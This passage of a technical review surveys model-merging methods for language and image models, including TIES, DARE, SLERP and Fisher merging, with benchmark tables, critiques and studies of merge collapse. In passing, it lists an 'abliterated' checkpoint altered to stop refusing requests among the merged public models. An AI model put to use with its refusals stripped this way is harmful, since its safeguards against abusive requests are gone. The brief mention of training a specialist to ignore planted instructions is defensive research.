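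Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from different tasks were usually close to perpendicular, and speculated that this limits interference when the vectors are added. But perpendicular vectors can still have opposite signs at many individual weights. Two long random vectors differ in sign at about half their entries, and they are almost perpendicular because the matches and mismatches cancel. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* instead identifies weight disentanglement, a property of the model's outputs, as the necessary condition for adding task vectors to work.

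### Giving important weights more influence

Plain averaging gives each specialist the same influence over every weight, however much its performance depends on that weight. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, used the Fisher information as a measure of importance. It records how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in a weight. For weight *j*, the estimate is

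F⁽ʲ⁾ = average of [∂ log p(y|x)/∂θ⁽ʲ⁾]²

over inputs x from the specialist's training data and outputs y drawn from its own predictions. The merged weight is then

θ⁽ʲ⁾ = (Σ λᵢFᵢ⁽ʲ⁾θᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)/(Σ λᵢFᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)

where the sums run over the specialists and λᵢ is an overall coefficient for each. Suppose the first weight has a Fisher value of 3 for A and 1 for B, the second has the reverse, and the values are equal for the other two. With equal coefficients, the merged task vector is (0.5, 0.425, 0.25, 0.025). Each specialist keeps more of its largest change than under plain averaging.

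The formula comes from treating each specialist's weights as the centre of a bell-shaped probability distribution and finding the weights with the highest joint probability. If all the distributions have the same width, the answer is the plain average. The Fisher values make a distribution narrower where a weight matters more. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) starts from the same joint-probability problem, but found that the empirical Fisher, a version that takes less compute, worked better for merging.

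A complete Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to store, so Matena and Raffel kept only its diagonal. This assumes that the harm from changing one weight does not depend on how the others change. Fisher merging also assumes that sensitivity near a specialist's weights is a good guide to what happens further away.

In their first test, Matena and Raffel downloaded five BERT checkpoints for each of three text tasks. Fisher merging beat plain averaging on all three and performed about as well as an output ensemble. They also mixed an ImageNet model with versions fine-tuned on other image sets. Fisher weighting gave about 1% higher ImageNet accuracy than plain weighting at the mixture that worked best on the other sets. Both experiments tested accuracy and robustness on closely related data, an easier goal than preserving unrelated skills.

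Estimating the Fisher values takes about as much computation as training on the same number of examples. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids most of this computation by reusing the record of squared gradients that common training algorithms already keep. In a merge of models for eight datasets, the substitute did considerably better than the Fisher estimate it replaced, so the method may not depend on accurate Fisher values. However, the substitute could perform poorly when the specialists were not fully trained.

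RegMean, another method that uses data, tries to reproduce each layer's outputs. If Xᵢ holds the inputs to a linear layer in specialist *i* and Wᵢ its weights, then the merged layer is

W = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ

This is the solution to a least-squares problem. It treats interference as a mismatch between outputs within each layer and does not account for how errors build up across layers. Yadav and colleagues point out that the data owners must also supply the matrices XᵢᵀXᵢ, which together are as large as the model.

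### Following an arc instead of a straight line

Averaging vectors that point in different directions makes them shorter. A has a length of 0.86 and B a length of 0.75, but their average has a length of only 0.41. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), a technique from computer graphics, follows an arc between the vectors. If Ω is the angle between them and *t* goes from 0 to 1, the result is

[sin((1 − *t*)Ω)/sin Ω] A + [sin(*t*Ω)/sin Ω] B

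A and B are about 120 degrees apart, so both coefficients are almost exactly 1 at the midpoint. The result is (0.40, 0.50, 0.50, 0.05), which points in the same direction as the plain average but has a length of 0.81, about twice as long. At the midpoint, SLERP is therefore task arithmetic with a different coefficient. It is based on the assumption that the loss of length causes the damage, and it does not resolve the conflict at the first weight.

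SLERP and plain averaging usually differ much less when people interpolate the complete weights rather than the task vectors. Specialists from one base model share most of their weight values, so the angle between their complete weight vectors is small. At an angle of 10 degrees, the SLERP midpoint is only 0.4% longer than the plain average.

Enthusiasts used both straight-line averaging and SLERP to merge versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most popular Stable Diffusion models were for some time merges, rather than the base models or ordinary fine-tuned versions. Their popularity suggests that people liked the images, but it cannot show that SLERP works better than straight-line averaging.

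### Resolving conflicts between signs

TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", was Yadav and colleagues' attempt to deal with conflicts at individual weights. It has three steps, here keeping the larger half of each task vector:

1. Trim each vector by setting its smallest entries to zero. A becomes (0.8, 0, 0.3, 0) and B becomes (−0.4, 0.6, 0, 0).
2. Add the trimmed vectors to elect a sign for each weight. The sum is (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0), so the first three signs are positive.
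3. At each weight, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign. At the first weight, −0.4 drops out and 0.8 remains. The result is (0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0).

If τ̂ᵢ is specialist *i*'s trimmed vector, the merged entry at weight *j* is the mean of τ̂ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ over the specialists whose entry has the same sign as Σᵢ τ̂ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾. The method then multiplies the merged vector by λ and adds it to the base model.

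The three large changes that survive keep their full size, but the result is worse for B at the first weight, where its own value was −0.4. That is 0.6 from the plain average and 1.2 from the TIES result. TIES therefore assumes that small changes are dispensable and that, where signs conflict, keeping one specialist's change intact is better than a compromise.

Yadav and colleagues found that, across eleven specialists, keeping only the largest 20% of entries in each task vector left average performance about the same. Reversing the signs of those large entries caused severe losses, while reversing the small ones made little difference. Even two trimmed vectors sometimes had opposite signs for the same parameter, and these conflicts became more common as the number of specialists grew.

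The main experiments used two sizes of T5 fine-tuned on seven language tasks and two CLIP models fine-tuned on eight image tasks. The table shows average scores. "Fixed" means that the values were preset, and "tuned" means that they were chosen using validation data from the tasks.

| | T5-base | T5-large | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
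| Joint training | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Plain averaging | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher merging | 68.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 82.2 |
| RegMean | 71.2 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 83.7 |
| Task arithmetic, fixed | 73.2 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES, fixed | 69.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 86.0 |
| TIES, tuned | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

Tuned TIES was the best merging method on all four models, but it scored well below joint training. With preset values it did worse than task arithmetic on T5-base, so the paper's claim that it wins in every setting is too strong. TIES also generalised better than the other methods to six language tasks that none of the specialists had trained on. With T5-large it scored 40.4 on these tasks, compared with 36.0 for RegMean, the next best method.

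Another experiment used eleven language tasks and (IA)³, which fine-tunes a model by learning a small set of numbers that scale its activations. TIES scored 66.4 and joint training 73.1. When Yadav and colleagues took the signs from the jointly trained model instead of electing them, the merge scored 72.0. Better signs could therefore close most of the gap, but getting these signs required the joint training that merging is meant to avoid.

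They also removed one part of TIES at a time. In the (IA)³ setting, the full method scored 70.7 on validation data. Without trimming it scored 70.6, without sign election 69.6, and with zeros included in the final average 67.5. Fixing the coefficient at 1 instead of tuning it lowered the score to 65.5. Tuning the coefficient also contributed more than any of the three steps on T5-base, so it's hard to attribute TIES's success mainly to its treatment of signs.

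### Dropping changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed DARE, for "drop and rescale". It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability *p* and divides the surviving entries by 1 − *p*:

δ̂ = *m*δ/(1 − *p*)

where δ is the original entry and *m* is 1 if the entry survives and 0 otherwise. With *p* = 0.5, the survivors double. Suppose one random draw keeps the first and second entries of A, and the second and third entries of B. The vectors become (1.6, −0.2, 0, 0) and (0, 1.2, 0.4, 0), and their average is (0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0). A different draw could have removed A's change to the first weight altogether.

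DARE usually precedes task arithmetic or TIES. Yu and colleagues proved that for a linear layer, the expected output after dropping and rescaling equals the original output. The same calculation shows that, averaged over many draws, DARE followed by plain averaging gives the same result as plain averaging alone. DARE can make collisions rarer, since at *p* = 0.9 both vectors keep a given entry only 1% of the time, but it has no rule for choosing which specialist's change to keep.

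The proof also doesn't account for the randomness of a single draw. Each rescaled entry has a variance of δ²*p*/(1 − *p*), which is nine times δ² at *p* = 0.9. A large layer sums thousands of these entries, so many of the errors can cancel. This may help explain why larger models tolerated more dropping. The 70-billion-weight version of WizardMath, a public mathematics specialist, still worked after 99% of its task vector was dropped, while the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions failed.

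DARE depends on fine-tuning changes being small and redundant, so that a random sample can stand in for the rest. Yu and colleagues found a case where this fails. WizardCoder is a coding specialist based on Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens. When Yu and colleagues calculated WizardCoder's task vector from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, many of its entries exceeded 0.01. Dropping 10% of the vector's entries lowered WizardCoder's score on a coding benchmark from 63.4 to zero. They concluded that DARE works well when most changes are within about 0.002.

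For most specialists, randomly dropping entries and rescaling the rest preserved performance better than keeping the largest entries, especially when few entries remained. This conflicts somewhat with the reasoning behind TIES and suggests that the small changes it discards may matter collectively, even if each one has little effect.

Yu and colleagues merged three public specialist models derived from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's response to an instruction over a reference response. GSM8K contains school math problems, and HumanEval and MBPP contain programming problems.

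| | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction specialist | 67.20 | 2.20 | 36.59 | 34.00 |
| Mathematics specialist | – | 64.22 | – | – |
| Code specialist | – | – | 23.78 | 27.60 |
| Task arithmetic | 69.03 | 58.45 | 18.29 | 29.80 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 69.28 | 56.48 | 23.17 | 31.60 |
| TIES | 65.91 | 62.55 | 21.95 | 30.40 |
| TIES with DARE | 72.50 | 58.00 | 29.27 | 31.40 |

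DARE improved instruction following and coding in these merges but lowered GSM8K scores, and every merge was worse at coding than the instruction specialist alone. Yu and colleagues highlight that merging the instruction and mathematics specialists with DARE raised the GSM8K score to 66.26, above the mathematics specialist, but task arithmetic without DARE reached 66.34. They also highlight a 19.57% improvement on MBPP over the code specialist after merging it with the instruction specialist, but the merged model scored 33.00, below the instruction specialist's 34.00.

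DARE made a much bigger difference to some TIES merges. Without it, a TIES merge of the instruction and code specialists scored zero on both programming benchmarks, even though each specialist could solve some of the problems on its own. With DARE, the merge scored 18.29 and 26.40. Yu and colleagues also used DARE to build a 7-billion-weight model that led Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in January 2024, but its average score was only 0.2 points higher than that of one of the models merged to make it.

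### Combining directions instead of individual weights

Subspace methods treat a layer's task vector as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to write it as ΔW = UΣVᵀ, a sum of perpendicular directions with different strengths. Crisostomi shows that these matrices are approximately low-rank, so a few directions account for most of the change from fine-tuning. The task singular vectors method keeps each specialist's strongest directions and makes the combined set perpendicular before merging, which reduces overlap between tasks. Iso-C adds the specialists' matrices first, then sets all the singular values of the sum to their average so that directions shared by several tasks do not dominate. If the entries of A + B are arranged as a 2 by 2 matrix, its singular values are about 0.75 and 0.30, and Iso-C changes both to 0.53. Both methods assume that specialists interfere because their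 directions overlap or differ in strength, which comparing signs weight by weight may not detect. Crisostomi tested task singular vectors on image classifiers with 8, 14 and 20 tasks, so those experiments do not show how well the method works for text generation.

### Searching for a recipe

DARE and TIES require the user to choose many settings, including how much of each task vector to keep and how much weight to give it. Akiba and colleagues let these settings vary by layer and searched for good combinations with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. It generates a group of candidate settings, scores the resulting models on chosen tasks, and then generates new candidates close to those that scored well.

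Akiba and colleagues also searched for new paths through the original layers, without averaging any weights. A token might go through several layers of one model and then continue in a layer of another. Enthusiasts already did this by hand and called it "frankenmerging". With 64 layers and a path of 60 steps, each step has 65 options, including passing straight through, which gives 65⁶⁰ or about 10¹⁰⁹ possible paths. To make the search manageable, they repeated the full sequence of layers *r* times, in order, and decided only whether to include each layer in each repetition, which leaves 2⁶⁴ʳ possibilities.

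The search produced a Japanese language model with 7 billion weights that could solve mathematics problems and outperformed some earlier 70-billion-weight Japanese models on Japanese benchmarks. Akiba and colleagues call this surprising because they had not explicitly trained the model for those benchmarks. However, they used task scores to choose the merge, which is a form of optimisation even without gradients. The result shows that a search can find a useful combination, but it does not establish that arbitrary Japanese and mathematics specialists will merge well.

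Evolutionary search works without a theory of where interference occurs, but it can lose skills that the scores don't measure. It also requires evaluating many candidates. Crisostomi's MERGE³ estimates performance from fewer questions using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, which reduces the computation needed for evaluation by up to a factor of 50.

### Models, specialists and tuning data

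Most of these experiments used image classifiers or small language models such as BERT and T5, whose "large" version has fewer than a billion weights. A classifier only has to choose the right label, whereas a language model writing a long answer can make a mistake at many points. The merges of 13-billion-weight models were closer to current practice, but they covered only three specialists and produced some of the worst failures. Controlled comparisons on current language models came later.

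Researchers had also trained many of the specialists themselves, under similar conditions. Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the learning rate degraded merged models faster than it degraded the individual specialists. They suspected this explained part of the variation in their results when they merged language models that other people had fine-tuned. A downloaded specialist may therefore score well on its own tests but still merge poorly.

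Tuning on held-out data also helped. On the smaller CLIP model, task arithmetic scored 70.1 with a tuned coefficient but only 60.4, worse than plain averaging, with the recommended value of 0.4. An owner who cannot share training data may be unable to share even a small validation set for this tuning.

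## Controlled comparisons on current language models

Researchers who introduced the main merging methods usually chose the specialists, tests and settings for their own experiments. More recent studies apply several methods to the same specialists, mostly using open language models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Their results differ on which method is best and how much merging improves performance, partly because some studies compare a merged model with its base model, some with its specialists, and a few with a jointly trained model.

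### Merging randomly chosen public models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested whether merging whatever public checkpoints are available improves a language model. They took twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four models from Hugging Face: Meta's Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The twelve for Llama 3.2 3B included mathematics and coding specialists, a home-automation model, a model for evaluating offers on the television programme *Shark Tank*, and an "abliterated" model, altered to stop refusing requests.

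Every method merged the same fifteen random subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 checkpoints, as well as the full set of twelve. The score was the average accuracy on sixteen multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense, science, medicine and reasoning.

Task arithmetic, TIES, task singular vectors and Iso-C were four of the six methods. Another, Model Stock, places the merged model on the line between the base model and the plain average of the specialists. The fraction of the way it goes is

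*t* = *N* cos θ/[1 + (*N* − 1) cos θ]

where *N* is the number of specialists and θ the average angle between their task vectors. If the task vectors are perpendicular, cos θ is zero and Model Stock simply returns the base model. The sixth method, Subspace Boosting, is an addition to other methods. A few strong directions tend to dominate a merged update, so Subspace Boosting raises the strength of the weaker directions to a cutoff value.

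The table gives the change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, averaged over the four base models.

| Method | 2 merged | 4 merged | 8 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
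| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Task singular vectors | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

On Llama 3.2 3B, task arithmetic beat the base model in 20% of two-model merges, 80% of four-model merges and every merge of six or more. But the gains were small, averaging 0.89 points with all twelve checkpoints. The best average for any base model and merge size was 1.62 points. The success rates for large merges also rest on less evidence than they seem to, because any two sets of ten checkpoints drawn from the twelve share at least eight.

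Hitit and colleagues conclude that only task arithmetic reliably improves on the base model, and that the other methods typically bring no notable improvement. Adding Subspace Boosting to task arithmetic slightly raised the score with twelve checkpoints but greatly lowered it in small merges. The figures for TIES with Subspace Boosting may contain a copying error, because on Qwen3 8B they match those for plain task arithmetic to within 0.01 points at every merge size, which would be a strange coincidence for two different methods. Excluding that base model reduces the gain with twelve checkpoints from 0.36 to 0.23 points.

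### The winning method was plain averaging

The formula that Hitit and colleagues give for task arithmetic adds the task vectors together, each with a coefficient of 1. Their experiments did something different. They ran the merges with MergeKit, a popular open-source toolkit, and left on a default setting that divides the sum by the number of specialists. With an overall coefficient of 1, the result is

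θ(merged) = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)/*n* = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ)/*n*

This is the plain average of the specialists' weights, the method that TIES and its rivals were supposed to improve on.

Dividing the overall coefficient by the number of specialists made accuracy much less sensitive to it. In merges of all twelve checkpoints, accuracy barely changed for coefficients between 0.1 and 1.9, but it dropped sharply at 10. After the division, a coefficient of 10 multiplies each task vector by 0.83, which is close to the full sum in the published formula. When Hitit and colleagues turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose.

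The checkpoints' task vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another. If *n* perpendicular vectors have equal lengths, their average is shorter than each of them by a factor of √*n*, so a merge of twelve moves only about 29% as far from the base model as a typical specialist does. Averaging therefore keeps the merged model close to the base model, and most of the checkpoints were worse than their base model before merging. The average checkpoint scored 1.11 points lower than its base model, and only a quarter of the checkpoints scored higher.

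This suggests a fairly simple explanation for the rising gains. Suppose that near the base model the score is a quadratic function of the weights. The average gain over random subsets of size *n* then has the form

gain(*n*) = *a* − *b*/*n*

where *a* reflects the changes that the specialists share and *b* the damage done by changes peculiar to each. Fitting the formula to the single checkpoints and the merge of all twelve gives *a* = 1.21 and *b* = 2.32. It then predicts the average gains for all the sizes in between to within 0.14 points. A good fit to a few averages doesn't prove the explanation, but it shows that the curve could arise from averaging away each checkpoint's individual faults. Hitit and colleagues read the gains as evidence that the checkpoints contain complementary knowledge, which the curve alone cannot establish.

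TIES, by contrast, got steadily worse as its coefficient rose from 0.1 to 1.9. Its trimming and sign election prevent much of the cancellation that keeps an average small, so large changes remain even when they are unrelated. Hitit and colleagues therefore ran TIES with a coefficient of 0.1, the lowest value in their search, which partly explains why its merges stayed so close to the base model. Task singular vectors and Iso-C ran at 1.0 and moved the weights much further, often 100 to 300 units from the base model, compared with less than 50 for task arithmetic. The ranking therefore partly reflects how far each method moved the weights, and a smaller coefficient might have reduced the subspace methods' losses.

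Hitit and colleagues chose the coefficients by merging all twelve checkpoints and scoring the results on the evaluation benchmarks. They then used the same values for merges of every size, which is another weakness because a pair of specialists may need different values than a group of twelve does.

### The best specialist as a baseline

A merge can beat the base model and still be worse than one of the specialists, so Hitit and colleagues also compared the task arithmetic merges with the best checkpoint for each base model. They report that merges of four or more checkpoints beat the best one on average for three of the four base models. When all twelve were merged, the margin was 0.82 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.72 for Qwen3 4B and 1.49 for Qwen3 8B.

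The checkpoints labelled "best" in this comparison cannot have been the best by the same measure. In the published results, 17% of the individual checkpoints outscored the "best" one for each Llama model, 67% for Qwen3 8B and 75% for Qwen3 4B. The "best" Qwen3 4B checkpoint scored 54.5, below the base model's 55.3, although a quarter of that model's checkpoints reportedly beat the base. These figures therefore don't show that the merges beat every specialist, though they may have.

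Even on the published figures, Llama 3.1 8B is an exception to the paper's claim that task arithmetic consistently outperforms all the checkpoints involved. Merging all twelve checkpoints raised its score 1.56 points above the base model but left it 0.58 points below the reference checkpoint. Only 13% of pairs beat that checkpoint, and no merge of more than two did. Whether the twelve-checkpoint merge succeeded therefore depends on whether it is compared with the base model or with a good specialist.

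### Specialists with clear roles

A random collection of public models is a hard test for merging. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *MergeBench* to evaluate merges of domain specialists because earlier tests had covered too few model sizes and tasks. Their specialists for Llama 3.2 3B, which Hitit and colleagues included in their collection, cover instruction following, mathematics, coding, multilingual text and safety. According to Hitit and colleagues' summary, merged models can keep much of each specialist's performance in its domain but do not surpass it.

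That is compatible with the small gains from random merging, because the two studies measure different things. In the MergeBench setting, a merged model can be useful if it does several jobs adequately, even if it scores below each specialist in that specialist's own domain. The sixteen benchmarks in the random-merging study measure general ability and do not include writing code or long mathematical solutions. An average of twelve models could score slightly higher on them while losing most of what the coding specialist had learned.

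Hitit and colleagues also tested specialists with more clearly defined roles. For each Qwen3 model, they collected three mathematics and three medical specialists, merged each trio, then merged all six. On Qwen3 8B, the merge of six performed almost the same as the mathematics merge on mathematics questions and the medical merge on medical questions. The results for Qwen3 4B were similar, although Iso-C and task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting showed larger differences between the one-domain and two-domain merges.

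They take this to confirm that the poor results in the main experiment came from mixing unrelated checkpoints. The test is too narrow for that conclusion. It shows that adding a second domain does little further harm, but each three-model merge may have lost some skill before the domains were combined. Comparing the six-model merge with the individual specialists would have shown how much of their ability survived.

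*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* takes the reuse of public specialists further, using a pool of nearly 1,000 LoRAs that people had trained from Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Adaptive merging usually selects some LoRAs from a pool and tunes their coefficients on data from the target task. Before this study, nobody had tested these methods on LoRAs from public repositories, and the earlier successes came from other collections.

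### Model size and the number of specialists

Yadav, Vu and colleagues studied much larger models in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, first released in 2024. Hitit and colleagues note that these models had up to 64 billion weights and came from PaLM, a proprietary Google family. Other researchers cannot repeat those merges, and PaLM is now several generations old. The open comparisons described here stop at 8 billion weights, so they provide little direct evidence about merging the largest current models.

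In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues fit a power law that relates a merged model's loss to model size and the number of specialists. The predicted loss is the sum of a floor that falls as the model grows and an additional loss that shrinks as more specialists are merged, with each new specialist helping less than the one before. They report that the law fits closely across several architectures and merging methods, both within the specialists' domains and across domains.

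The quadratic model of random merges above has the same general shape, with a limit that adding more specialists cannot pass. Such a curve could help someone judge whether an eleventh specialist is worth adding. It is less useful for choosing that specialist, because a smooth average can hide large differences between individual merges of the same size. The law also describes cross-entropy loss, and a small improvement in loss may not produce better answers to coding or mathematics problems.

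### Merging against joint training

Hitit and colleagues did not compare merging with joint training, which beat every merge in the older experiments with T5 and CLIP. One of the few newer tests that include joint training uses a model quite unlike a modern chatbot.

Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, merged versions of Laya, a network with 421 million weights that picks an answer from a list in a single pass and never writes text. They fine-tuned the released model on 2,818 examples, then trained each specialist from the same released weights on those examples plus a set aimed at one weakness. The four specialists in the main test were trained to handle misleading option names, sort human-resources requests, ignore instructions planted in the text, and cope with long passages of filler.

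Their measure is the share of a specialist's improvement that the merged model keeps:

share kept = (merged score − plain fine-tune's score)/(specialist's score − plain fine-tune's score)

Measuring how much of the specialist's improvement the merged model keeps is more demanding than dividing the merged model's accuracy by the specialist's. If the plain model scores 60, the specialist 90 and the merged model 81, the merged model has 90% of the specialist's accuracy but only 70% of its improvement over the plain model. The high retention figures in some merging studies, such as those for CLIP, use the ratio of accuracies, which is the more generous measure.

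| Way of combining the four specialists | Share of improvement kept | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of their changes | 52% | +1.7 |
| Full sum of their changes | 42% | −9.0 |
| TIES | 64% | +1.5 |
| Joint training, two versions | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 |

Joint training outperformed the specialists on their own skills, perhaps because examples intended for one skill also helped with others. Ensembles of the models' predictions kept between 26% and 54%, so weight averaging was not the only source of loss. DARE did not fix the full sum either.

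The 95% intervals around these estimates are wide, running from 50% to 76% for TIES and from 3% to 63% for the full sum. Replacing one specialist with another trained using the same recipe changed the share kept by up to 8 percentage points for the average and 23 for the full sum. But joint training has a clear advantage over merging in this experiment, since both of its intervals start at 104%.

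Khan and colleagues found that the specialists' changes pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.45. This may partly be because they calculated every change by subtracting the same plain fine-tune, which has training noise of its own. If training noise were the only difference between the models, each pair of changes would have a cosine of about 0.5 because both would contain the same subtracted noise. The measured changes were only 1.0 to 1.1 times as large as the difference between two runs of one recipe. Adding four such changes in full would subtract the plain model's noise four times, which may explain some of the damage to general accuracy.

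The study carefully tests one small encoder, Laya. Another AI model generated and labelled its training examples, and most of the test questions came from the same process. Retraining Laya takes about five minutes on a consumer graphics card, so merging saves very little. Joint training takes far more compute for a large language model, and we cannot infer from these results how large the gap would be for such a model. The results show that merging can lose almost half of the specialists' gains even when the models are closely related.

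### Outputs and internal representations

Merging can change both a model's answers, which determine its benchmark scores, and the information stored in its hidden states. Sigrist and Waldis (2025) measured both in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*. They merged the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 7B, an older Alibaba model, with its mathematics version and, separately, with its coding version. For each pair, they compared plain averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES, and TIES with DARE.

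The merged models usually scored between their two parents on tests of reasoning, science and general knowledge, but they scored below both on hard competition mathematics. SLERP did best overall, followed by averaging and task arithmetic. Both versions of TIES did worst and often scored below both parents.

Sigrist and Waldis measured how easily linguistic properties of a text can be read from the hidden states in a model's last layer by training simple classifiers to predict them. They used more than 160 tasks, from word structure to reasoning. Many merged models did better than both parents on word and sentence structure, especially those made from the instruction and mathematics models.

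Rankings from the internal tests, which use classifiers to detect information in a model's last layer, were only weakly correlated with rankings from the question-answering tests. A merged model can therefore contain more detectable information about grammar than its parents and still answer questions less well. The classifiers cannot show whether the model uses the information they detect. Mathematics scores are the better guide when choosing a merged model to solve mathematics problems. The internal tests are more useful for finding out whether poor answers come from missing information or from a failure to use it.

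### Why the studies disagree

The ranking of TIES depended heavily on which specialists were merged. It kept more of the specialists' gains than averaging did for Laya, but performed worst on the Qwen2.5 pairs and barely improved the models in the random merges. For Laya, the large changes agreed in sign 88% of the time, so TIES could keep what the specialists had in common at nearly full strength. The public checkpoints had almost perpendicular task vectors, so there was little agreement to preserve, and TIES mostly kept large changes that averaging would have diluted.

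Even for Laya, TIES at full strength was among the methods that lost accuracy on customer-support tickets written in a mixture of languages, with losses of up to 7.7 points. The plain average stayed within 2.6 points of the original fine-tune on both these tickets and public benchmark questions. A method that does better on the specialists' own tasks may therefore lose accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

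Tuning can also change how the methods rank. Khan and colleagues raised the share kept by TIES from 64% to 76% by trying other settings, but the higher figure is optimistic because they chose the best setting using the test questions. Without validation data to tune on, people must use preset values, and the random merges show that a value safe for averaging can be far too large for TIES.

An average over tasks or merges can hide important results. Merging all twelve Llama 3.2 3B checkpoints with Iso-C improved the score on PROST, a test of physical reasoning, by 13.07%, but lowered average accuracy over the sixteen benchmarks by 2.48 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting beat the base model in 67% of four-model merges, yet the average change was −8.55 points. The other five merges must therefore have lost an average of at least 25 points, which the success rate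 alone does not show.

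## Experiments on merges that collapse

Some merges lower scores by far more than the few points that separate most methods. The merged model may get nearly every question in a test wrong or fill its replies with zeros, although each specialist works well alone. Researchers call this merging collapse, but they measure it against different baselines. Cao and colleagues compare the merged model with each specialist on that specialist's own task. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the base model. If a merge erased everything the specialists had learned and matched the base model's scores, the first comparison would show a loss, while the second would rate the merge harmless.

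### Merging eight tasks at once

For each specialist, Cao and colleagues calculate

merging loss = (merged model's score / specialist's score − 1) × 100%

A fall from 80 to 60 is therefore a loss of 25%. They set no threshold at which a loss becomes a collapse.

They fine-tuned eight base models, from the small T5-Base to Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each of eight tasks from GLUE, an older collection of short English classification tests. They then merged the eight specialists from each base model by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. With plain averaging, the mean loss ranged from 13.7% on Qwen2.5-3B to 29.0% on T5-Base. DARE did worse than plain averaging on every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored zero on both the grammar and sentiment tasks. Each task has only two possible answers, so the merged model had almost certainly stopped giving valid ones.

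Cao and colleagues also drew 25 random groups of eight from 64 public LoRA specialists for Mistral-7B, and scored the merged models' answers by their overlap with reference answers. In two thirds of the groups, the largest of the eight drops in score exceeded 30%, and only one group kept every drop within 10%. The worst of eight results is a harsh measure, but an average can obscure a severe drop. In one group merged by plain averaging, the score fell by 78% for one specialist and by no more than 16.5% for any other, and the mean drop was 13%.

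### Two tests with unusual scores

Much of the GLUE loss comes from two tasks. WNLI tests whether a model understands what a pronoun refers to. Every WNLI score that Cao and colleagues list for the Qwen models is a whole number of seventy-firsts, so the test apparently has only 71 questions, each worth 1.4 percentage points. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Recalculating the average loss from plain averaging without these tasks gives:

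| Model | All eight tasks | Without WNLI | Without WNLI and QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7% | 8.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.0% | 9.6% | 6.3% |

Removing WNLI cuts the performance loss from merging by a third to a half, and the apparent tendency of larger models to merge worse nearly disappears. The WNLI failure is too large to be noise. Plain averaging reduced Qwen2.5-14B's score from 60 correct answers out of 71 to 9, far fewer than guessing would give on questions with two possible answers, so the merged model either favoured the wrong answer or gave replies that did not count. Still, 71 questions are a weak basis for estimating how much merging reduces performance in general.

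On QQP, seven of the fifteen Qwen merges scored exactly 63.2%, including all five merges of Qwen2.5-7B. Different methods are unlikely to produce identical scores unless the models gave every pair of questions the same answer. The score would then be the share of pairs for which that answer, probably "no", is correct. This is an inference, because Cao and colleagues give neither the class shares nor the individual answers. If it is right, the merged models may still distinguish the two kinds of pair internally, and adjusting how they choose an answer could recover some of the lost accuracy.

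### Tasks and methods

Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the task rather than the merging method. In an analysis of variance on GLUE, they found large differences between tasks (p = 2.4 × 10⁻³⁶) but no significant difference between methods (p = 0.575).

Tasks clearly matter, but the evidence that methods do not is weak. Three of the five methods were nearly the same. The formula for combining task vectors is again the plain average, and SLERP's scores were within 1.4 points of the plain average's on every Qwen2.5-3B task. The analysis also treats differences between tasks as noise when it compares methods. Because losses ranged from 2% to 75%, it could easily miss a real effect. DARE's average loss on Qwen2.5-7B was 62.6%, more than three times that of plain averaging.

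### Hidden states as a warning sign

To predict which specialists would merge badly, Cao and colleagues ran them on the same 40 inputs, five from each task, and measured the distances between their hidden states in the last layer. They converted each distance *d* into a similarity:

similarity = (largest distance in the group − *d*)/(largest distance − smallest distance)

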